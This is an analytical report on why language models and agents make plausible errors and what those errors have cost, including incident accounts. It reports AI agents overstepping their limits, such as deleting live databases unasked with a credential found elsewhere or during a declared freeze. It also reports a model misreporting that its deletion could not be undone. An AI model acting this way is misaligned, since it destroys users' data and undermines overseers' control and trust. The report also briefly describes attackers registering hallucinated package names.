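A base model tends to be calibrated because it is trained to minimize log loss. Suppose a model assigns a total probability of 0.70 to the texts it rates as likely, but those texts make up 80% of real text. Raising their total to 0.80 and lowering the rest to match would reduce the average loss by about 0.026, so training will make this adjustment if it can.

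Neither paper claims that hallucination is unavoidable in general. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could answer "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong, but it would predict text very poorly. Post-training can move a model in this direction, but it makes the model less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala also found no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times or that follow a rule, such as sums. Errors in arithmetic or in counting letters have other causes, such as tokens hiding the letters of a word.

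This suggests that errors in tool calls are more likely in arbitrary details, such as ID numbers, than in common commands. The command `df -h` appears in many texts, so a model should rarely get it wrong. But the number that identifies one company's storage volume may appear once or never and can't be worked out from a rule, so a model can get it right only by finding it in its current text.

### Tests that reward guessing

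Post-training could teach models to admit when they don't know. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. But Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays scores about three points, while one that admits it doesn't know scores zero. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers only as right or wrong. One of these was SWE-bench, where a failed repair scores the same as an honest report that the agent couldn't find the fault.

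They propose to tell the model what an error costs. Suppose a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" scores 0. A model that is right with probability p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and guessing pays only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 factual questions with a stated penalty for wrong answers. As the penalty rose, the models declined to answer more often, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative total scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

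The same calculation applies to actions. If deleting the right volume saves an administrator $10 of work and deleting the wrong one costs $20,000, the deletion is worthwhile only if the agent is more than 99.95% likely to have the right volume. Training on tests that don't penalize errors doesn't teach an agent to apply such a threshold.

### What critics say about the theory

The theory predicts that language models will make more errors about birthdays than about capital cities. Some critics think it explains something that needs no explanation. InfoQ (2025) quotes a commenter on the website Hacker News who says that once people think of these systems as predictive models, wrong predictions are no surprise. It also reports the view of Rebecca Parsons of the software consultancy Thoughtworks that everything a language model produces is a hallucination, and that people find some of them useful.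 She is right that the same process produces true and false statements, but her view doesn't help predict which statements are likely to be false.

To derive their bound, Kalai and Vempala assume that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common in text. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the second assumption, the bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough. Real facts also have patterns. For example, someone who eats the same lunch every day is predictable, and Kalai and Vempala accept that models may make fewer errors about such people.

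*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models also repeat common human misconceptions, which appear in the training text many times. Rewarding "I don't know" wouldn't remove these errors, because a model may be confident about them rather than guessing. Kalai and colleagues (2025) identify another limit, which is that some errors depend on information outside the prompt, as when a user asks about phones and means landlines. This matters for agents because an administrator who asks one to delete "the old server" may have a particular server in mind.

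### Why plausible errors pass a format check

The format of a tool call is the easiest part to learn because every example repeats it, so training removes badly formed calls long before it removes wrong values. The errors that remain in a good predictor's output mostly have the right form, so a format check can't catch them. Kalai and colleagues (2026) label pre-training "Optimizes plausibility, not correctness" in a diagram.

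Models sometimes write commands to install software packages that don't exist, an error that researchers can measure. A package is ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models for help with an invented npm package, and 16 of them answered as if it existed. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example, a list of options and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest error rate of the 17, said that another invented package came from Microsoft. Such details make a reader less likely to check whether the package exists.

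These questions already contained the false name. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls this induced hallucination. In natural hallucination, the model makes up the name itself. For the best-known measurement of this, Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples generated by 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models didn't exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) gives the overall share as 19.7%, with 205,474 different invented names.

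Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the test with the same questions on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they wrote. The open model no longer did worse than the others, but the best of the five was no better than the best model of 2024. Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with under 2 billion parameters, and found that 24.7% of their Python package names were invented. With access to retrieved information, the share fell to 11.5%.

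Churilov, an independent researcher who worked alone, later checked his results against the live registries and lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, because many of the supposedly invented package names turned out to be correct. Some packages have one name for installation and another inside a program. He didn't test agents that can search a registry before installing anything.

When a model predicts a package name that doesn't exist, the error usually does no harm because the install command fails. But anyone can register that name. Attackers can prompt models for code, collect the nonexistent package names in the output, and publish malicious packages under those names. The same command then installs the malicious package, and checking that the package exists doesn't catch the problem.

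Churilov measured how often this happens. About six months later, 25 of 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had been registered. At least one of those packages contained malware. Others may have been harmless, since researchers and defenders also reserve such names. If 4% of all package names in the models' answers are invented, and the registered ones appear as often as the other invented names, about four in 10,000 package names would point to a package that a stranger registered afterwards. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

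All five models had 104 invented package names in common. A malicious package published under one of them could therefore reach users of several companies' models, and asking a second model to check the first would not reliably help.

### Tests of unintended harm by agents

Harm done by agents is harder to count than invented package names, and researchers can't let agents damage real systems to measure it. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, used a language model to simulate the tools instead. In 144 test cases with 36 sets of tools, even the safest agent made a potentially harmful mistake 23.9% of the time, according to an automatic evaluator. Human reviewers judged that about two-thirds of the failures ToolEmu found would also be failures in the real world. The agents were built on models from 2023, so the figure is only of historical interest.

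Newer tests focus more on requests that seem harmless. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) alters ordinary instructions so that they stay natural but become ambiguous in a way that could lead an agent to do damage. Each instruction must be one that a reasonable user might give without knowing of the danger. The test rates the possible harm from 0 to 100, where 50 is a clear but reversible problem and 75 is substantial or lasting damage.

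*SEAM* (2026) uses hazards that an agent can recognise only by combining two harmless facts. They involve everyday matters like allergies, medicines and child safety. For example, an agent might read about a guest's nut allergy in one window, then order a cake with almonds in another, filling in every field of the order form correctly.

These tests don't show how often agents do harm in ordinary use, because the researchers choose situations in which harm is likely. *SEAM* doesn't compare its harm rates with those of other tests, because each test counts different kinds of harm. Many earlier tests also can't show whether an agent that did harm had completed its task, which *VeriHarm-Bench* is meant to do. To learn its own error rate, a company has to check a sample of its agents' real calls.

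### Calculating the expected loss

With such a sample, a company can estimate what errors will cost it on average:

expected loss = N × e × r × u × L

- N is the number of tool calls.
- e is the share of calls that are wrong.
- r is the share of wrong calls whose effects are irreversible.
- u is the share of those irreversible errors that nobody catches in time.
- L is the average loss from each one that gets through.

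Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 calls a month and one in 1,000 is wrong, for a total of ten wrong calls. If one in 20 of those is irreversible and the barriers miss half of the irreversible ones, an average of 0.25 a month get through. At $20,000 each, the expected loss is $5,000 a month.

The expected loss is a product, so halving any one factor halves it. A model that made a tenth as many errors would reduce it to $500 a month. A separate backup that left only one wrong call in 200 irreversible would have the same effect without any change to the model. But credentials that give an agent access to all the company's data might raise the average loss per event to $200,000 and the expected loss to $50,000 a month.

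The shares have to refer to the right group of errors. A company whose barriers catch half of all wrong calls may use 0.5 for u. But if most of the caught errors are badly formed calls that would have done nothing, the barriers may catch only one in ten of the plausible calls with irreversible effects. Then u is 0.9, and the expected loss is $9,000.

If the errors are independent, a company that loses an average of $5,000 a month loses nothing in 78% of months and has about three losses a year. Suppose the losses also differ greatly in size, with 99% of them costing $10,000 and 1% costing $1,010,000. The average loss is still $20,000, but more than half of the expected total comes from the large losses, which happen about once in 33 years. The company has a 74% chance of going ten years without one. If it does, its recorded losses will average $10,000, half the true figure, and the agents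 will seem safer than they are. If 1,000 companies used agents in this way, each year about 30 of them would lose more than a million dollars.

Errors aren't always independent. An agent that has the wrong volume number may use it in every call it makes that night, so the ten wrong calls expected in a month can all come in one night. Companies that use the same model can also make the same mistake simultaneously. The expected loss stays the same, but the loss on a single bad night is much larger.

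## What have these errors cost so far?

Most of the public evidence about the harm from agents' mistakes comes from individual stories, usually told by the person who suffered the loss. The most detailed story is about PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day, and Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, published its own a few days later.

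### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a coding program, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for tests, when it came across a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The agent searched for an access key, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send Railway a one-line request to delete a storage volume. The request gave the volume's ID and didn't mention an environment. The volume held the live database, and Railway's software deleted it in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

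Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains, and says he didn't know it could also delete volumes. He complains that Railway's customers can't restrict a key by operation, environment or resource, so every key gives full control. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes part of this. Railway offers keys limited to one workspace, or to one project and even one environment within it, but Crane's key covered his whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the choice wasn't obvious to someone creating a key, and that the easiest route produced one with more access than the work required. A key limited to the staging environment should have prevented the accident. But Crane needed a key that could only manage domains, and none of the three kinds Abdelwahab lists is limited in that way.

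Railway also had a 48-hour delay that would have made the deletion harmless, but it didn't cover the route the agent took. Railway's *Restore Deleted Volumes* (2025) had introduced the delay so that customers could restore volumes they deleted in the dashboard, the website where people manage their services. When a program sent the request, the deletion still took effect at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published a week after the accident, announced the same 48 hours for those requests.

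At first, the most recent backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to pick up rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. He expected that problem to take weeks to fix.

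On 27 April, Crane wrote that Railway's chief executive had told him the data had been recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data again. He explains that Railway keeps off-site copies in case of disasters, and that the agent's request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer. If so, the agent hadn't destroyed every backup, although Crane believed it had when he wrote his post.

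Many accounts still give the earlier version. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor with an AI-written summary, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The 30-hour figure seems to come from Crane's post, where it is how long he had waited for a clear answer about recovery. By then his customers were working again with the old backup.

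Reports also disagree about the task. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) calls it infrastructure optimisation. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources". Crane's post contains no such command, and Abdelwahab also writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database. So the agent apparently took a destructive step that no request called for, rather than misreading a request to clean up.

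Crane mainly blamed Railway, but also Cursor, which had advertised protection against destructive commands. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many readers blamed Crane instead. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time of the recovery. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab gives a monetary figure for the damage, which in the end was mainly several days of disruption and a lot of manual work.

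### What a "confession" is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain why it had acted. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, that it hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane and many headline writers called this a confession.

But the model produced this answer in the same way as any other text. An admission of guilt is a likely continuation of a text that contains a catastrophic deletion and a demand for an explanation, whatever computation led to the deletion. Readers can check some of the answer against the log, which shows that the request didn't specify an environment, but they can't check the claim about a guess because Crane's post doesn't include what the model wrote before it sent the request. A guess is a plausible cause, and it resembles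 the invented identifiers described earlier, but the confession adds little evidence for it.

Even the model's admission that it broke the rules is partly doubtful. The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands to git, a program that tracks versions of code, and a request to delete a storage volume isn't a git command. An engineer would understand that the rule was meant to cover such a request, but a model could have sent it without violating the rule's wording.

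Abdelwahab describes how Railway's software treated the agent's request like any other request with a valid key. A faulty script could therefore have deleted the database just as easily. This description explains more than his simpler claim that a "next word predictor" will do what a next word predictor does, which would be equally true of an agent that had stopped and asked Crane for help.

In an earlier case, a model gave a misleading account of its own accident. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service that builds software from instructions in a chat. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that on the ninth day the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze and written that nothing more was to be changed without his permission. When asked why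 it had deleted the data, the model wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". It also wrote that the data couldn't be restored, but Replit's rollback function worked when Lemkin tried it.

The model was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, and he might have given up on it if he had believed the model. The freeze had existed only as text in the conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which protects live data even when a model doesn't follow an instruction.

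Many developers still work without such a separation. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Here too the model wrote that it was to blame. The developer had given it unlimited rights. The backups saved only part of the data, so more was permanently lost than at PocketOS or Replit, although the case received far less attention.

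### Human error or AI error?

In two other cases, the company involved denies that AI was the cause. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption of an Amazon cloud service two months earlier. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had let the agent make changes, and it deleted an environment to rebuild it. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, because someone had set the access controls too broadly, and that only one service in one region had failed.

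Both accounts can be true. An engineer may have given the agent too much access, and the agent may then have used it badly. By this report's definition, that is an accident involving an agent, whichever error the company names as the cause. But a count of "AI incidents" would include the case under the newspaper's description and could leave it out under Amazon's.

The second disputed case may be the most expensive of the deletions and is the least certain. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of the television competition *The Challenge Sverige*. Its anonymous sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. They estimated that several hundred days of work were lost, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*.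 The raw footage survived, but Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the premiere moved from 22 November to an unspecified date in 2027.

The broadcaster, TV4, changed its account over time. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first blamed a technical fault and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said this wasn't a case of an AI agent acting on its own and the main problem was Mastiff's failed backup. TV4 later announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* quotes a flat denial from Lindqvist, although TV4's own news department had at first repeated the newspaper's version.

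Lindqvist's first statement would still be true if an employee had told an agent to tidy up the server and it had deleted the wrong folder. TV4's later statement seems to rule that out. However, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 hasn't published the details of its investigation, so outsiders can't check its conclusion any better than they can check Aftonbladet's sources. The only undisputed point is that the backup failed, which is why the season was lost when the files were deleted, whoever or whatever deleted them.

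### A transfer and a sentence

An agent can also lose money directly. Lobstar Wilde was an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. In February 2026 a stranger asked it for a few hundred dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, supposedly for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent sent its entire holding of a coin named after it. Press reports mostly valued the coins at about $250,000, but selling so many at once pushes down the price of a little-traded coin, and the recipient reportedly got only about $40,000 for them. The developer, Nik Pash, attributed the mistake to a restart that left the agent without a record of the coins it already held. Nobody could cancel the transfer, because it went directly from one wallet to the other without a bank.

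In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a chatbot's false statement was enough to make the airline owe a customer money, without any tool call. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer also linked to a page stating that the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied, but received no refund.

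The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, decided the case in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission, because the argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, hadn't taken reasonable care that the chatbot's answers were right, and caused him to lose money by relying on one. He had no reason to know that one part of the website was more accurate than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, which came to 812.02 with interest and fees.

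The airline never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the case may not involve a hallucination, though people often cite it as an example of one that cost a company money. In November 2022, the chatbot may well have chosen from answers that an employee had written. The tribunal's reasoning applies either way, because a company owes the same care over a statement it publishes, however the statement was produced.

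### Who has to pay

The ruling concerns a company and its customer. If the same reasoning were applied to PocketOS, Crane would find it hard to argue to the car-rental companies that the agent was responsible instead of him. A small-claims tribunal doesn't bind other courts, but California has adopted a similar principle in legislation. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously.

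It is harder to say whether PocketOS could recover its own losses from Railway, Cursor or Anthropic. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Crane said he had contacted lawyers. The answer depends largely on the companies' contracts, in which software suppliers commonly limit their liability, often to what the customer has paid them over some months. A court would also have to divide the fault among several parties, including PocketOS, because PocketOS had stored a powerful key in an ordinary file, Railway's software had accepted an irreversible request without confirmation, and the agent had sent that request without being asked to.

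The European Union's new Product Liability Directive would not help a company in this position either. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for destroyed data, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. A student whose dissertation an agent deleted might still have a claim.

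### Why nobody knows the total

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Even an accurate count would not show how dangerous agents are without the number of tasks they carried out. There would be one known case for about every 5,300 tasks if agents had carried out a million in the same period, but one for about every 53 million if they had carried out ten billion.

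The count of known cases is also incomplete. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo describes asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The agent reportedly deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 megabytes of backups, and set up an empty one. Abdelwahab writes that this agent asks the user to review every destructive operation before it takes effect, so either the user approved the change without noticing, or the protection came later or failed, or the account is wrong. The post has no replies, while Crane's post about a very similar loss had six million views by 28 April, according to NDTV.

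Stories like Crane's, which had nine seconds, a swearing chatbot, a well-known model and stranded customers, spread more widely than news of ordinary losses. Suppose agents cause 10,000 accidents in a year, of which 9,900 cost $500 each and 100 cost $50,000 each. The total is $9.95 million, and the average is about $1,000. If the press reports one in 1,000 of the small accidents and half of the large ones, the public will know of about 60 cases, with an average loss of about $42,000. Anyone who relied on these cases would overestimate the average loss by a factor of 42 and miss more than 99% of the accidents. The known losses would add up to about $2.5 million, a quarter of the true total.

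The incident databases have the same biases because they depend on published reports. According to the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor collects and classifies incidents automatically from news sources. Both include the PocketOS incident, so adding their totals would count it twice. The AI Incident Database's entry reports that Railway helped recover data, while the OECD's summary describes significant data loss, so a researcher's estimate of the damage would depend on which one they used.

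Some mistakes become public only because a developer discloses them. Observator News reports, from a document Anthropic published, that in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent invented information about an unsolved murder to a US police website while carrying out test tasks. The false tip burdened whoever had to look into it. A company that finds such an error in its logs usually has little reason to announce it, and the people affected may never learn that an agent was involved.

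The losses would be difficult to add up even with a complete list. Lobstar Wilde's transfer cost $250,000 at the market price, or $40,000 measured by what the recipient received. Crane cites a figure of $57,000 for a deletion in a website's content system. The only figure for the television season is several hundred days of work. At 300 days and $500 a day, that would be $150,000, not counting the delay to the broadcast, which may have cost more. There are no published figures for PocketOS, Replit or the developer in Antipov's report.

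A fair assessment would also subtract the damage people would have done without agents. Railway introduced its 48-hour delay in 2025 with human customers in mind, and one of the mistakes it listed was selecting the wrong environment. In January 2017 an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted data on the live database server because he thought he was working on the secondary one. The company lost about six hours of data and found that its backup methods had failed too. Agents may make this mistake more or less often than engineers do, and the published cases can't show which.

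Cloud providers could measure how often agents and people delete data by mistake. If a provider waited 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, customers could restore the ones they regretted deleting, and the share of deletions restored would give an error rate. This would include small mistakes that never make the news. To calculate separate rates for agents and people, the provider would have to know which requests came from agents, but Railway's software did not distinguish the request that deleted PocketOS's database from any other.

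## Can these errors injure people or damage equipment?

A wrong prediction can cause physical harm if a person acts on it or if it controls a machine. The strongest evidence for this is harm that has already happened. The next strongest is failure in physical tests, where a real system handles real objects or recordings but nobody gets hurt. Failure in simulation is weaker evidence, because a simulation may leave out something that would have prevented the harm or made it worse. The weakest is conjecture about what could happen, even from experts.

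### Three months of sodium bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who developed bromide poisoning after consulting a chatbot. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He then went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper end of the normal range. He began to hallucinate and tried to leave, and the hospital held him involuntarily. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

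The man was certainly harmed, but it is unclear what part the chatbot played, because the doctors never saw the conversation. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He told them he had read there that bromide can replace chloride, and they thought the answer had probably referred to other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

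Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap and that the doctors had asked it about removing chloride from the diet. The case report supports neither claim.

The answer may not have been a hallucination, since bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, but the same answer can be dangerous when applied to cooking. As with the user who asked about phones and meant landlines, the error depends on something the user didn't write. No software carried out the advice, so the only safeguard was the man's own judgement. In 2025 OpenAI told Live Science that it was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice.

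### Words that nobody spoke

Whisper, OpenAI's 2022 speech-recognition model, predicts a transcript token by token from the sound and the text so far. In 2024 Koenecke and colleagues used it to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these, 38%, or roughly 50 transcripts, were harmful because they described violence, invented associations or implied false authority. This was a test on real recordings, and "harmful" describes the words rather than any injury they caused.

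Invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses. During a pause, the sound provides little information about which word to write, so the model's prediction depends more on which text is common. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested recordings without any speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the large-v3 version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of them, often subtitle-style phrases or repeated acknowledgements.

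The rate depends heavily on the sounds in the test. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026), Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.9% for the same version on another set of recordings, and reduced it to 27.3% by adjusting the network's internal activity. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech. Other speech models have the same fault. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four of them produced text for 25% to 36% of noise recordings, and the paper's own model did so for 4.5%.

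Developers have also trained other models, including Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* warns that this can spread the fault, although *Calm-Whisper* cites a finding that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

A plausible invention in a speech transcript is hard to recognise without the recording, although *Calm-Whisper* argues that reviewers can usually recognise and remove invented passages. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that a transcription tool for doctors, built on Whisper, erased the original audio. An invented allergy or dose in a patient's record could then lead to the wrong treatment. The link to treatment is conjecture, since these studies measure transcription errors and don't follow patients.

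### When a movement is a token

A model can also control a robot directly. *RT-2* (2023) describes a Google DeepMind model that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs the robot's next movement as tokens. The model divides each dimension of movement into 256 equal steps and writes each action as eight whole numbers. Seven describe what the robot's hand does, and one ends the task (*Open X-Embodiment*, 2023). The model learned from web text and images together with recordings of robots, so its control of the robot is behaviour cloning.

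When RT-2 controls a robot, the software restricts its output to tokens that stand for valid movements. Like the format check on a tool call, this ensures that the robot can carry out the action, but not that the action is right.

Suppose an arm has a range of one metre and the model outputs one of the 256 numbers to set a position along it. Each step is 1,000/256 = 3.9 millimetres, so a number that is one too high puts the hand about 4 millimetres off. RT-2's numbers describe changes in position, which cover a shorter range. If a single command could move the hand at most 5 centimetres in either direction, the same error would be about 0.4 millimetres.

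Some wrong tokens are far from the right one, however, and log loss doesn't distinguish near misses from large errors. If the recorded number is 128, two models that give it the same probability have the same loss, even if one puts the remaining probability on 129 and the other puts it on 255. On the one-metre arm, choosing 129 causes an error of 4 millimetres, while choosing 255 causes an error of half a metre.

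Predicting tokens has an advantage over predicting a single average movement. If a robot passes an obstacle on the left in half of the recordings and on the right in the other half, the average movement goes straight into the obstacle. A token model can give each side a probability of 0.5 and pick one. OpenVLA, an open token model from 2024, also uses 256 steps. Other models get the same advantage without movement tokens. Physical Intelligence's π0, also from 2024, refines random numbers over several rounds into a short sequence of movements.

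Choosing the wrong object is usually more serious than making an inaccurate movement. The model receives a new camera image after each movement, so its next prediction can correct a 4-millimetre error. But if a user asks for vinegar and the robot reaches for the drain cleaner next to it, every movement may be accurate, and the images show a hand approaching a bottle, just as in recordings of successful work. A limit on the arm's force could keep the robot from crushing someone's fingers but not from pouring the wrong liquid.

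Such robots often fail in physical tests, though the tests mostly measure competence rather than safety. In Google DeepMind's 2023 tests, RT-2 completed about 62% of tasks with objects, backgrounds or surroundings that were new to it. In 2025 the company Andon Labs published Butter-Bench, in which language models directed a robot vacuum cleaner through household errands such as delivering butter. The best model scored 40%, while people controlling the same robot averaged 95%. TechCrunch reported that some of the robots fell down stairs, which could damage equipment. A failed errand usually means only that the task wasn't completed, so these scores can't be converted into a rate of injury.

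In November 2025, a former head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots, sued the company after it dismissed him. He alleged that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash about 6 millimetres deep into a steel refrigerator door. The company denied his allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Even if a robot did cut the door, the cause could have been a faulty motor or ordinary control software rather than a wrong prediction.

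### Simulated nuclear crises

Nobody can test decisions about nuclear war physically, so researchers study them with games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a language model play all eight nations in an invented world for 14 turns. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, from negotiating trade to launching a full nuclear attack. The researchers told the model in its prompts that these actions would have real consequences. They tested five models in three scenarios, with ten simulations for each combination.

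One of the models was GPT-4-Base, the base model of GPT-4, so this is a rare test of an almost pure predictor as an agent. About 7% of its actions were nuclear in each of the three scenarios. For the four post-trained models, the share was between 0% and 0.21%, and GPT-4 itself took no nuclear action in any of its 30 simulations. But GPT-3.5 scored about as high as GPT-4-Base on the study's overall measure of escalation, partly because it took about twice as many actions.

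The 7% figure doesn't show that the base model strongly favoured nuclear war. An agent that picked at random from the list would choose any given action 3.7% of the time, so even a model that largely ignored the consequences would often start a nuclear war. The comparison with GPT-4 is also inexact, because the base model could take in less text and so didn't receive the list of past actions.

The models had to write their reasoning before they acted. Before one full nuclear attack, GPT-4-Base wrote "I just want to have peace in the world." Before another, it noted that many countries have nuclear weapons and concluded "We have it! Let's use it." In other turns it copied the instructions for the reasoning field, wrote "blahblah" or reproduced the opening text of *Star Wars*. These are plausible continuations of some text, but many of them give no reason for the model's action.

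Rivera and colleagues caution that the models' stated reasons probably don't explain their choices. But unlike the "confession" at PocketOS, these reasons came before the action and may have influenced it. The researchers suggest, but haven't tested, that models escalate because writing on international relations deals more with how conflicts escalate than with how they end.

Later models still escalate in such games. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. None ever chose to give in or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. The 95% figure in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) includes threats as well as the use of weapons, and all-out nuclear attacks were rare. To imitate accidents, the game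 occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars came about this way.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions about crises involving real countries. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, mostly a threat. Random answers would have given 40%, since two of the five options were nuclear. When the researchers asked the same question five times with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. A model that gave its most common answer to each question 84% of the time would produce about the same level of agreement.

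A model's move in a game may not show what it would decide in a real crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that several of nine models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game. In that game, a launch wins immediately and the other side can't retaliate. Leo Keay argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, that abstract games reveal little about real escalation. His own evidence also comes from simulations, in which a model was given military doctrine and historical cases and nuclear use was usually limited.

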